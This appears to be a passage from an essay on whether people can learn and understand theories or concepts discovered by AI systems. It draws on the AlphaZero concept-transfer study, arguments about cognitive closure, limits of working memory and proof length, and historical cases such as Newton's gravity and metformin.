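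Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero did not share with people. The study, first posted in 2023, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and represents it as a vector, a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. The team first compared how the network responded to positions from AlphaZero's own chess games and from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857. In layer 23, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The difference was small, but it suggested that AlphaZero's own games were a place to look for unshared concepts.

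The search then went as follows:

1. The team collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever separated the two versions must have been learned late in training, so it was more likely to be advanced.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker lines that it had considered. They looked for a vector **v** such that **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ at every step, where **z**⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen line and **z**⁻ its activity along a weaker one. Out of all such vectors they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few non-zero entries.
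3. They tested whether each concept was teachable to another AI system. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the best moves in positions showing the concept. It trained on some of these positions, and the team tested it on others.
4. They tested for novelty by rebuilding each vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games and again from directions found in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error.

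The teachability step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and the novelty step removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 concepts survived both steps.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

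| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the paper calls statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But if the sample is the 13 concepts, the numbers of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still not be due to chance, but it would be much less certain than the published figure suggests.

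It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have primed them to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to that. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions could have settled the matter. The team did make this comparison with the AI student. Training on a concept's positions helped most with that concept, but it also helped with random positions more than training on random positions did. Some of the benefit therefore came from good teaching material in general, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

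In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose a natural move that brought a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly exposed. Several moves later, this allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept behind this puzzle before training, and two of the four new ones afterward.

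Nobody has fully explained the concept. Schut and colleagues describe it as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but warn that this may not capture it. They also say it is not immediately clear what common feature AlphaZero detects in the example positions. They mapped the concept's connections to named chess concepts and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these narrow down its meaning only a little.

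The grandmasters learned from examples, much as Kuhn's physics students learned the word "force". They could apply some of the concepts to new positions, which is one part of understanding, but this did not give them or the researchers a statement of what they had learned. In chess that may not matter much, because a player only needs to find the move. A scientist who had learned a concept this way could use it but would struggle to explain it in a paper or argue about it with a colleague.

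### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly to avoid needing a shared language, but expected that other fields might require new words. Been Kim, a member of the team, took up this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people should coin words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want machines to use precisely. A good new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

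One method adds a made-up word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. Researchers adjust the new word's list using examples of the behaviour they want the word to stand for, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the first experiments, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made its answers more varied.

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), extended this to concepts such as flattery and deliberately wrong answers. The researchers also asked the models to explain the new words in ordinary English. A fluent explanation may not be a translation of anything, as Davidson argued with his Saturnians, so the researchers put the explanation into a prompt in place of the new word and checked whether the model still behaved the same way. Often it did. But some of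 the synonyms that passed this test looked unrelated to the concept to human readers, so a description can work for a model without helping a person understand the concept.

The researchers mostly chose human concepts for these experiments because they needed to know what each new word was supposed to mean. The experiments show that a new word can connect a person to something inside a model. It is still unknown whether people could learn an unfamiliar machine concept through such a word. A name would help them refer to the concept and collect examples of it, but chemists who were given the word "phlogiston" would still have had to learn the theory around it.

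### Explaining machine-made detector designs

Krenn's group used a program to design gravitational-wave detectors. The program has no learned concepts to extract, so any new idea would be in the finished designs. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), a preprint of work published in 2025, describes how the group found the designs and tried to understand them.

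Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny changes in distance by sending laser light along arms several kilometres long. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one, so the team built a single adjustable template, a grid of beam splitters and mirrors with up to several hundred settings. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so changing the settings can turn one layout into another. A program called Urania ran about a thousand searches in parallel, kept the best results, and removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

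As a baseline, the team optimised the settings of Voyager, a planned upgrade of the LIGO detectors in the United States, for each type of signal, so any design that still beat it had to have a better layout. The preprint usually gives the number of such designs as 50, but its breakdown by type of signal adds up to 59. At best, these designs were between 2.2 and 5.3 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, depending on the signal. For collisions between neutron stars, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. Because the volume of space a detector can survey grows with the cube of its sensitivity, this could make detections almost 69 times as frequent.

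Krenn and colleagues explained three of these designs in detail. They let a program strip out unnecessary parts, then simplified the layouts by hand and optimised them again. In most of the designs they examined, light enters the two arms from the sides and meets at a beam splitter in the corner, whereas in LIGO it starts at the beam splitter. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves as LIGO's does but can use weaker lasers. The supernova design also contains mirrors weighing only ten grams, which the light pushes as if they were on a spring. The signal becomes about a thousand times stronger, while the noise rises only slightly. Physicists already knew about such optical springs, but the team describes this one as a new generalisation.

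At least three of the designs have now been explained, so Krenn and Champion's remark that half a year of analysis had failed to explain the designs can only apply to others. However, to get a version of the neutron-star design that was simple enough to describe, the team accepted half the original's sensitivity. They can explain the simplified design, but they may not know what makes the original more sensitive. The lost sensitivity may depend on many small adjustments with no common idea behind them, or on an idea that the simplification removed.

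The team explained some of the designs through known effects, as one would expect of explanations that physicists could find fairly quickly. The remaining designs may work in similar ways, since many share the same unusual layout. The team published the whole collection, hoping other physicists would find new techniques in it.

### Research ideas that people are unlikely to have

The 2026 paper *Alien Science* presents a method for finding untested research directions that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to propose, given their previous work. The method breaks papers into small conceptual units and groups recurring units into "idea atoms". One model then scores whether a set of atoms would make a coherent project, and another scores how likely the research community is to think of it. The method picks combinations that score high on coherence and low on likelihood.

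The paper applies this to about 7,500 recent papers on language models. It reports that the resulting research directions are coherent and more varied than those a language model proposes when asked directly. However, only carrying out the research could provide evidence that a project would succeed; a model's coherence score does not.

Every atom comes from a paper that people wrote, so the concepts are not alien, despite the title. A researcher can follow each part of a proposal, and only the combination is unusual. This may make the method useful, because it could lead people to ideas they would otherwise have missed, in a vocabulary they know. But it cannot reach a concept that can't be built from atoms in the existing literature.

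### What a search for teachable concepts leaves out

The AlphaZero study establishes that people can probably learn some machine concepts that are new to them. It cannot show that people could learn most such concepts, because the grandmasters saw only those that had passed a test of teachability.

The rejection of 97.6 per cent of AlphaZero's candidate concepts does not show that they are unteachable. The student in that test was another version of AlphaZero, so the test did not directly measure what people can learn. Many of the rejected vectors may not have been concepts at all. Schut and colleagues expected some to apply only to a single position, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, which leaves no general idea to teach.

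Other concepts never reached the filter because the search could find only those that correspond to a single direction in the network, with few non-zero entries, and it looked for one concept behind each plan. It would have missed a concept that is spread across the network in a more complicated way, or one that makes sense only together with several others. If Kuhn was right that people learn terms such as "force" and "mass" in groups, this method may miss precisely the most foreign parts of a machine's framework.

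Five of the 13 concepts brought the grandmasters no improvement, but this does not show that those concepts are beyond people. With only four puzzles before and four after, one lucky or unlucky answer could change the result. The players also had limited time and could not ask AlphaZero how it would respond to a different move.

Researchers could better estimate the share of concepts that are unteachable by drawing a random sample before testing whether any can be taught. They could remove each concept from the network, measure how much worse it plays, and discard those whose removal makes no difference. Then they could try to teach the rest to strong players, with plenty of time and several methods. The share that nobody learned would be a rough upper limit on the share of unteachable concepts in the sample, since better teaching might still reduce it. If it kept falling as the teaching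 improved, that would support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism. If no player could learn certain concepts by any method, those would be good candidates for alien concepts, although the players might only have lacked the right teacher.

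## Whether some true theories exceed human minds

Even the best teacher might fail to teach a grandmaster some of AlphaZero's concepts, because human minds might be unable to form them. Philosophers debated this possibility long before AlphaZero, mostly in connection with consciousness, which some thought people would never be able to explain.

### McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor on closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure". In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he defines a type of mind as closed to a property P, or a theory T, if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of P or an understanding of T. Closure is relative to the kind of mind, so something closed to a rat may be open to a monkey, and something closed to a monkey may be open to people. A property is no less real because some minds are closed to it. Electrons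 exist even though monkeys cannot think about them.

McGinn illustrates this with an imaginary mind that works as David Hume thought human minds do, so that all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it cannot perceive one. It could notice that salt dissolves in water and wonder why, but it could never find the explanation. McGinn believes people are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how the brain produces experience, but he argues that human minds cannot form a concept of that property.

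He built on earlier work by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) report in *The end of science?* that Chomsky considers the existence of such limits a truism, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. Fodor made the more general claim that any finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This would apply to machines as well as evolved minds, so an AI system would have blind spots of its own.

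The biological version of the argument can be set out in four lines:

1. The human mind is an organ that evolved by natural selection.
2. Every evolved organ has limits.
3. So there are limits to what the human mind can grasp.
4. So some truths lie outside those limits.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Few scientists would dispute that human brains evolved, but this tells us little about what people can understand. Steven Pinker argues that natural selection would not have produced brainpower that our ancestors didn't need. Nicholas Rescher argues instead that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Both infer what brains can do from what they evolved to do, and reading shows how unreliable this inference is. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so brains cannot have evolved for it, yet most children learn to read.

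Minds can be limited in more than one way. An adding machine cannot play chess, however long it runs, because it can only add. A general-purpose computer is limited instead by how much memory and time it has. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may resemble the adding machine and people the computer. This would weaken a popular analogy between people and monkeys. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, the astronomer Martin Rees suggests that some concepts may be as far beyond people as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. But the monkey's inability to understand Darwinism doesn't show that people have the same kind of limit, since they have language and mathematics and can add to both.

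The step from the third line to the fourth is the weakest. Human minds could have a limit and still be able to understand everything that exists, so the argument needs another premise, that reality contains something beyond that limit. McGinn supports this premise by pointing out that nothing in the concept of reality guarantees that all of it is open to human minds. That seems right, but as he acknowledges, it shows only that closure is possible.

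If any true statement counts, some truths do exceed human minds, but this is uninteresting. A list of the positions of all the grains of sand in the Sahara would be true, and nobody could hold it in mind, but scientists would not regard it as a theory they had missed. Some other truths are out of reach for reasons unrelated to minds. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of events beyond the edge of the visible universe, which no observer in our position could see. They count a case as cognitive closure only if the obstacle lies in the mind, holds in principle, and rules out a true theory completely.

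McGinn later gave a more specific account of the human limit, conjecturing that people can understand things only as combinations of basic elements that interact according to laws, and that consciousness is not related to the brain in this way. Boudry and colleagues reply that the conjecture has little to do with current cognitive science. Diana Pérez finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive, especially those that rely on the mind being divided into specialised modules. Physics also seems to provide a counterexample. When two particles are entangled, a full description of each particle alone does not determine the state of the pair, yet physicists have a precise theory of such pairs. McGinn could answer that the theory still describes the pair mathematically as a combination of elements. But if his conjecture allows this kind of combination, it is less clear why it should rule out a theory of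 consciousness.

### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry mainly object that McGinn conflates two conditions. People are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce the true theory of it. They are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. McGinn concludes that people are representationally closed to the link between brain and mind, but his evidence is that people feel bewildered: the head spins, and no explanation seems to make sense.

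Quantum mechanics shows why this evidence is weak. Physicists can calculate the behaviour of a particle in a superposition of two places, and experiments confirm the results, even though the idea conflicts with common sense. A false theory can also make sense to people, as Ptolemy's astronomy did for centuries.

McGinn could reply that his definition mentions "an understanding of T", so a theory people could write down but never understand would still count as closed. This reply matters for AI because a machine could give people a theory they would never have found themselves. They would then have representational access to the theory, but Vlerick and Boudry's objection would not show that they could understand it.

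People can understand a theory without finding it intuitive. Boudry and colleagues report that experts in quantum mechanics often know what sort of result to expect before they calculate it in detail, whereas beginners have to trust the mathematics. By de Regt's test, these experts understand the theory. The worrying case would be a machine's theory that people could use only to calculate results, even after working with it all their lives.

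### Notation, tools and groups

Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure usually consider a single unaided brain, although science depends on writing, instruments, mathematics and other people. Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, even though nobody can picture one. The physicists involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson together know every detail behind it, though no single physicist does.

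Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have concluded that humans, being adapted to slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues therefore argue that their opponents must show that no possible combination of aids to human thinking, including future ones, could bring people closer to a solution.

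That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims to know that a particular problem is permanently closed, but someone who only thinks closed theories may exist doesn't have to meet it. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it records the theories people found. A theory beyond human minds would have left no trace in that history, or only an unsolved problem that looked like any other.

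Working in groups also helps people understand some theories more than others. Hundreds of people can share the work on a particle detector because one team can understand the magnets while another understands the software. If a theory made sense only when someone considered all its parts together, each group member would have a part that explained nothing by itself.

Boudry and colleagues accept that science might slow down. They expect a limit to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last, rather than a wall. This is plausible, but progress could still stop if the next step requires more resources than any society is able or willing to commit.

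### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch takes a stronger position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), calling people "universal explainers". In his view, people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and this process can explain anything that is explicable. Like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, he relies on the fact that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and he thinks the brain is such a computer. An alien or a machine might think faster or remember more, but people could make up the difference with computers. He thinks that calling part of the world inexplicable to people in principle is much like appealing to the supernatural.

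If Deutsch is right, no true theory requires a kind of thinking that people lack. But his argument from computation has the same gap as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's analogy, since a person can carry out a program without understanding what it does. Deutsch can reply that people create explanations as well as follow rules. That is true, but his claim that they could create every explanation then rests on the past success of science rather than on a theorem about computers.

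Even if human minds are universal in principle, they are also limited by memory and time. Someone who read 1,500 characters a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 16 billion characters in sixty years. At that rate, reading an explanation of 63 billion characters once would take about 240 years. Computers can store and search the text, but this does not mean that any person understands the explanation.

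Limits of this kind are a weaker form of closure than McGinn's. A longer life, a larger memory or a shorter version of the theory could overcome them, but would not help a mind that could not form the concepts. Without them, though, scientists would be as unable to understand the theory as if they could not form its concepts. Rees seems to have something similar in mind when he suggests that people may reach their limits first with very complex systems, such as our own brains.

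### How many variables people can handle at once

Psychologists have measured one of these limits, the number of interacting variables people can consider together (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005, *How many variables can humans process?*). This is difficult to measure because people usually break a large problem into smaller ones. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who treats creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step and doesn't think about each ingredient.

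The team therefore used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the others, so people cannot consider the variables one at a time. In one made-up data set, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference was stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. It becomes a three-way interaction if the influence of flavour on the preference depends on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

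The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data. They looked at bar graphs, completed sentences to describe the interactions correctly, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every variable had two values. To separate the effect of the number of variables from the effect of the amount of information, the team compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars, and a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones.

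| Variables that interact | Result |
|---|---|
| Three | More accurate and faster than with four |
| Four | Significantly less accurate and slower than with three |
| Five | No better than chance |

Confidence fell as well, and after the harder problems participants made remarks such as "I kept losing information". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process at once. This fits with research on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central capacity of working memory at three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) proposes that working memory and reasoning have related limits.

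The experiment doesn't show that people cannot understand a theory with five variables. It tested 30 people on one kind of unfamiliar problem, without giving them years to practise. Scientists deal with many variables by combining them into new ones. For example, the Reynolds number combines a fluid's density, speed and viscosity with the width of the pipe, and an engineer who has learned to use it can judge from that single quantity whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent.

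A theory would be much harder to understand if five or more of its variables interacted and could not be usefully combined. People could still write it down and have a computer work out its consequences, but they might never learn to foresee them. They might also fall back on a simpler version without noticing what it left out. Halford's team warned in a University of Queensland statement (2005) that workers with too many variables to consider may do this and make the wrong decision.

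### Regularities with no short description

Whether a theory can be made short enough for people to understand depends partly on what it describes. Computer scientists measure the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

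Counting shows that most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, or bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

A string that cannot be shortened contains no regularity, so there is no theory of it for humans to miss. The relevant cases are data that can be shortened, but only to a description that is still very long. Suppose that the shortest description of a trillion bits of data is a billion bits long. The data are highly regular, since the description is a thousand times shorter. But at eight bits to a character, the description would fill about 125 long novels, and any shorter text would have to leave something out.

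Such strings exist in mathematics, but it is less clear whether nature contains similar regularities that matter to science. Biology is a likely place to look, because evolution has accumulated many particular arrangements that may not follow from any small set of principles. Even there, a short approximate theory might capture most of what people want to know, as temperature does for a gas. An AI system that used the full description would then predict better than people could, but its advantage would come from millions of details with no further principle underlying them.

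It is also generally impossible to prove that a long theory has no short version. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system, there is a number such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Finding a short description proves that one exists, but someone who fails to find one usually cannot prove that there is none.

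### Short theorems with enormously long proofs

In mathematics, even a statement that fits on one line may be true for reasons too long to read. The logician Kurt Gödel studied the lengths of proofs in a paper of 1936. The following sentence, built with a technique of his, shows how a short theorem can require a gigantic proof. Let S be a formal system that covers arithmetic and proves only true statements:

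"This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

If the sentence had such a proof, it would be false, and S would have proved a falsehood. So it has no such proof, which means it is true. S can also prove it, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and a proof could consist of checking that none of them proves the sentence. But any proof of the sentence in S must have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

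More generally, however fast a computable formula grows, some theorems of S have shortest proofs that are longer than the formula allows. If a computable formula did give a maximum length for the shortest proof of every theorem, a program could decide whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can do this for systems such as S.

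Yet the argument above showed in a few lines that the sentence is true, because it assumed that S proves only true statements, which S itself cannot prove. Gödel showed that moving to a stronger system can enormously shorten the proofs of infinitely many theorems. George Boolos gave a less artificial example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). His inference has a short proof in second-order logic, which allows general statements about properties as well as things. In ordinary first-order logic, which allows them only about things, any proof would need more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

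A theorem could still be within human reach even if a machine's proof of it were too long for anyone to read, because an axiom or concept that people lack might make the proof short. But no method can determine in every case whether a shorter proof exists in some other acceptable system, and some theorems may have no proof that a person could follow.

### What would count as evidence of closure

A long failure to find a theory is the most obvious sign that it is beyond human understanding, but McGinn himself calls such failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded. Confusion is no better evidence, because people have come to understand theories that once confused them.

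McGinn tries to do better by examining every route to the missing property. He argues that people could discover it only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain, and that neither would reveal it. If these were the only routes and both were blocked, this would establish closure. Vlerick and Boudry object that he would have to rule out all future science as well as the science of his day. He also needs to know a good deal about a property that he says nobody can grasp. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* says that people would have to measure their "cognitive space" from within.

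An AI system would make the question easier to study because researchers could compare it with human minds. If the system kept making correct predictions that people could not match, this would be good evidence that there was something to grasp. Researchers could then investigate why people failed to grasp it. Suppose the system's theory required considering twelve variables together. Researchers could limit the system to four at a time, let it search for ways to combine the variables into fewer, and test whether it could still grasp the theory. If it always failed, and people failed on other theories with the same structure but succeeded on those without it, a memory limit would explain the human failure better than bad teaching.

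This would be evidence of the weaker kind of closure, though someone might still invent a concept that reduced the twelve variables to three. McGinn's stronger kind would be harder to support, because researchers would need to predict which concepts people cannot form, and cognitive science has no account of concept formation good enough for that. Repeated failures to understand the theory could not prove either claim, because someone might still come to understand it, which would refute both.

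Researchers may therefore have to decide what to do with a theory without knowing whether anyone will ever understand it. If they wrongly conclude that humans can't understand it, they may give up too early. But if it takes people 300 years to understand a theory that predicts which drugs will work, doctors will have to decide long before then whether to use it.

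## Theories used before anyone understood them

Doctors, physicists and mathematicians have often used treatments and theories that nobody could explain, for decades or even centuries. Even if they were right to do so, whether scientists could use an AI's theory in the same way depends on what the earlier users knew and what they were missing.

### Newton's gravity

In 1687, Isaac Newton published the law that any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The law does not explain how the sun can pull on the earth across empty space. In the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the *Principia* in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity and wrote "I frame no hypothesis". He thought it enough that gravity exists and follows laws that account for the motions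 of the planets, the comets and the sea.

The rival theory did have a mechanism, since followers of Descartes held that vortices, whirlpools of invisible matter, carry the planets round the sun. This is easy to picture, but Newton showed that it does not fit the planets' motions. Each planet speeds up as it nears the sun, and a vortex could produce this only if the time its parts took to go round grew as the square of their distance from the sun. But from one planet to the next, the time grows as the distance to the power 3/2. At four times the distance, the first rule gives a period 16 times as long and the second gives 8 times, so one fluid cannot obey both. Comets also cross the planets' paths in all directions, which they could hardly do if vortices filled the sky.

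According to *Gravity: Manifest or Mechanical?*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz rejected Newton's theory because he thought it required a constant miracle and made gravity a "Scholastic occult quality", the kind of hidden power medieval philosophers had used to explain whatever they could not account for. Samuel Clarke, who defended Newton, replied that the means of attraction could be invisible and non-mechanical and still be natural, as long as it acted regularly. *Gravity, Occult Qualities, and Newton's Ontology of Powers* examines Newton's own reply that gravity is no more mysterious than inertia, which nobody had explained either. This is a fair point, since every explanation stops somewhere, but it does not explain what causes gravity.

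In the meantime, the law's success with things as different as planets, comets and tides justified using it. Its users understood why planets move as they do, because they could derive the orbits from gravity, and they could extend the law to new bodies, but they did not understand why the law itself held. *Earlier Theories of Gravity*, an article written after physicists had accepted the conservation of energy, still calls gravitation "the most incomprehensible of all forces".

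In 1915, 228 years after Newton published his law of gravity, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained gravity as a curving of space-time. It also explained why heavy and light bodies fall equally fast in a vacuum, which looks like a coincidence in Newton's theory. But it did not provide the mechanism of pushing and pulling parts that Leibniz had wanted, and it showed that Newton's law was only approximately true.

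### The calculus

Newton and Leibniz had also invented the calculus, which mathematicians used with great success to work out rates of change. To find how fast *x*² grows, they increased *x* by a small amount *o* and calculated

[(*x* + *o*)² − *x*²]/*o* = 2*x* + *o*.

They then let *o* vanish, which left the correct answer, 2*x*. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that they had to treat *o* as nonzero to divide by it, and then as zero to drop it. He argued that a mathematician who gives up an assumption must also give up everything derived from it. He asked whether these vanishing increments were the "Ghosts of departed Quantities".

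Berkeley did not dispute the results. He thought the method's errors cancelled, so that a mathematician using it arrived "though not at Science, yet at Truth". He worked this out for the tangent to a parabola. On the curve *y*² = *x*, starting where both are 1, increasing *x* by 0.21 raises the curve by 0.1 and the tangent by 0.105. Mathematicians treated the two rises as equal, which on its own would make the tangent's rise too small by 0.005. But their rule for calculating the curve's rise ignored the square of that rise, so it gave 0.105, which was too large by 0.005. Berkeley pointed out that the errors cancel exactly, however large the step is.

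Berkeley compared users of the calculus to a sailor who applies rules from astronomy without understanding them. The comparison understates the problem, because astronomers understood the sailor's rules, whereas nobody had yet given a fully sound justification of the calculus. Its users did have results they could check. For example, the Greek geometer Apollonius had already proved where the tangent to a parabola lies, and the calculus gave the same line. Berkeley answered that people who justify their principles by their conclusions are relying on induction and have given up proof. He was right, but induction can be a good enough reason to use a method.

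The Mathematical Association of America credits Berkeley's attack with helping to start work on firmer foundations for calculus. A review of Moritz Cantor's *Vorlesungen über Geschichte der Mathematik* gives Benjamin Robins most of the credit for an early, consistent account of limits, but mathematicians reached the modern definition only in the nineteenth century. Under that definition, the rate of change is *L* if, for every margin of error ε greater than zero, there is a distance δ greater than zero such that the quotient differs from *L* by less than ε whenever *o* is within δ of zero but not equal to it. For *x*², the quotient 2*x* + *o* differs from 2*x* by the size of *o*, so δ can equal ε. Berkeley's objection no longer applies because *o* never has to be zero. In 1966, Abraham Robinson showed that the older reasoning with infinitely small quantities could also be made rigorous.

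### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction. In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs the wavefunction, and Max Born proposed the rule that connects it with experiments. The wavefunction assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that result. If the amplitudes for finding a particle in the left and right halves of a box are 0.6 and 0.8, a measurement will find it on the left 36 per cent of the time and on the right 64 per cent. Physicists adopted the rule because it worked, although they did not agree on what the wavefunction is or why a measurement has only one result.

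Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics means. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a survey that *Nature* carried out for the theory's centenary in 2025. The Copenhagen interpretation, which treats the wavefunction mostly as a tool for predicting what observers will measure, had the most support, at 36 per cent. Another 15 per cent preferred the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. Only 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct. Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything* gives the response rate as 7 per cent, so the exact figures may not hold for all physicists. But CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports disagreement at every career stage, so a younger generation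 does not seem to be settling the matter.

All these physicists do the same calculations, and computer chips and medical scanners rely on the results. Specialists understand the theory by de Regt's test, even though they cannot agree on what it describes. Three quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace it. If they are right, that theory may provide the explanation, as a later theory did for gravity.

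### Metformin

Some drugs came into use without a real theory of how they worked. Metformin, the most widely prescribed glucose-lowering drug for type 2 diabetes, derives from the French lilac, a plant that European healers used for centuries. *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin Action* dates its first synthesis to 1922 and renewed interest in it to 1957, when the French physician Jean Sterne published his studies of such compounds. European doctors began prescribing it around that time, without knowing how it lowered blood glucose.

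Researchers long thought that metformin worked mainly by making the liver release less glucose. *Metformin increases glycolysis and the stress-induced cytokine GDF15 but not FGF21* describes growing evidence that it acts in the gut instead. The drug is 30 to 300 times more concentrated in the intestine than in the blood, and it lowers glucose less when injected into a vein than when swallowed. *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses data from people and experiments on male mice to trace many of the drug's effects to one step in how cells lining the intestine produce energy. Other researchers propose that it acts in the brain, though *Beyond the Liver* describes the evidence as largely preclinical. After nearly seventy years of use, there is still no agreed explanation of how metformin works.

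Doctors were able to use metformin because they could observe what happened to patients. *A new perspective on metformin therapy in type 1 diabetes* attributes the drug's worldwide success to a large British trial published in 1998, in which obese patients with type 2 diabetes who took it had a 33 per cent lower risk of heart attack. Before then, doctors had used it cautiously.

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the biologist Matthew Carter considers metformin as a precedent for AI-generated science. He warns against relying on that precedent because the drug came from a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. An AI-designed drug may differ less than this suggests, since researchers could put it through the same animal studies and trials, and it would lack only the centuries of folk use.

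### A missing explanation and missing content

An eighteenth-century astronomer could write down Newton's law of gravitation, calculate an orbit from it by hand, and teach it to a student, but could not explain why it holds. A scientist with an opaque model may also be unable to state the general theory, knowing only what the model predicts in the cases someone has run.

| | Can people state it? | Can they calculate with it? | Can they teach it? |
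|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitation in 1713 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The calculus in 1734 | The rules, but not clearly what they are about | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum mechanics in 1926 | Yes, except for what counts as a measurement | Yes | Yes |
| Metformin in 1957 | Only that it lowers blood glucose | No | Only how to prescribe it |
| An opaque machine theory | Only that its predictions have been right so far | Only by running the machine | Only how to use it |

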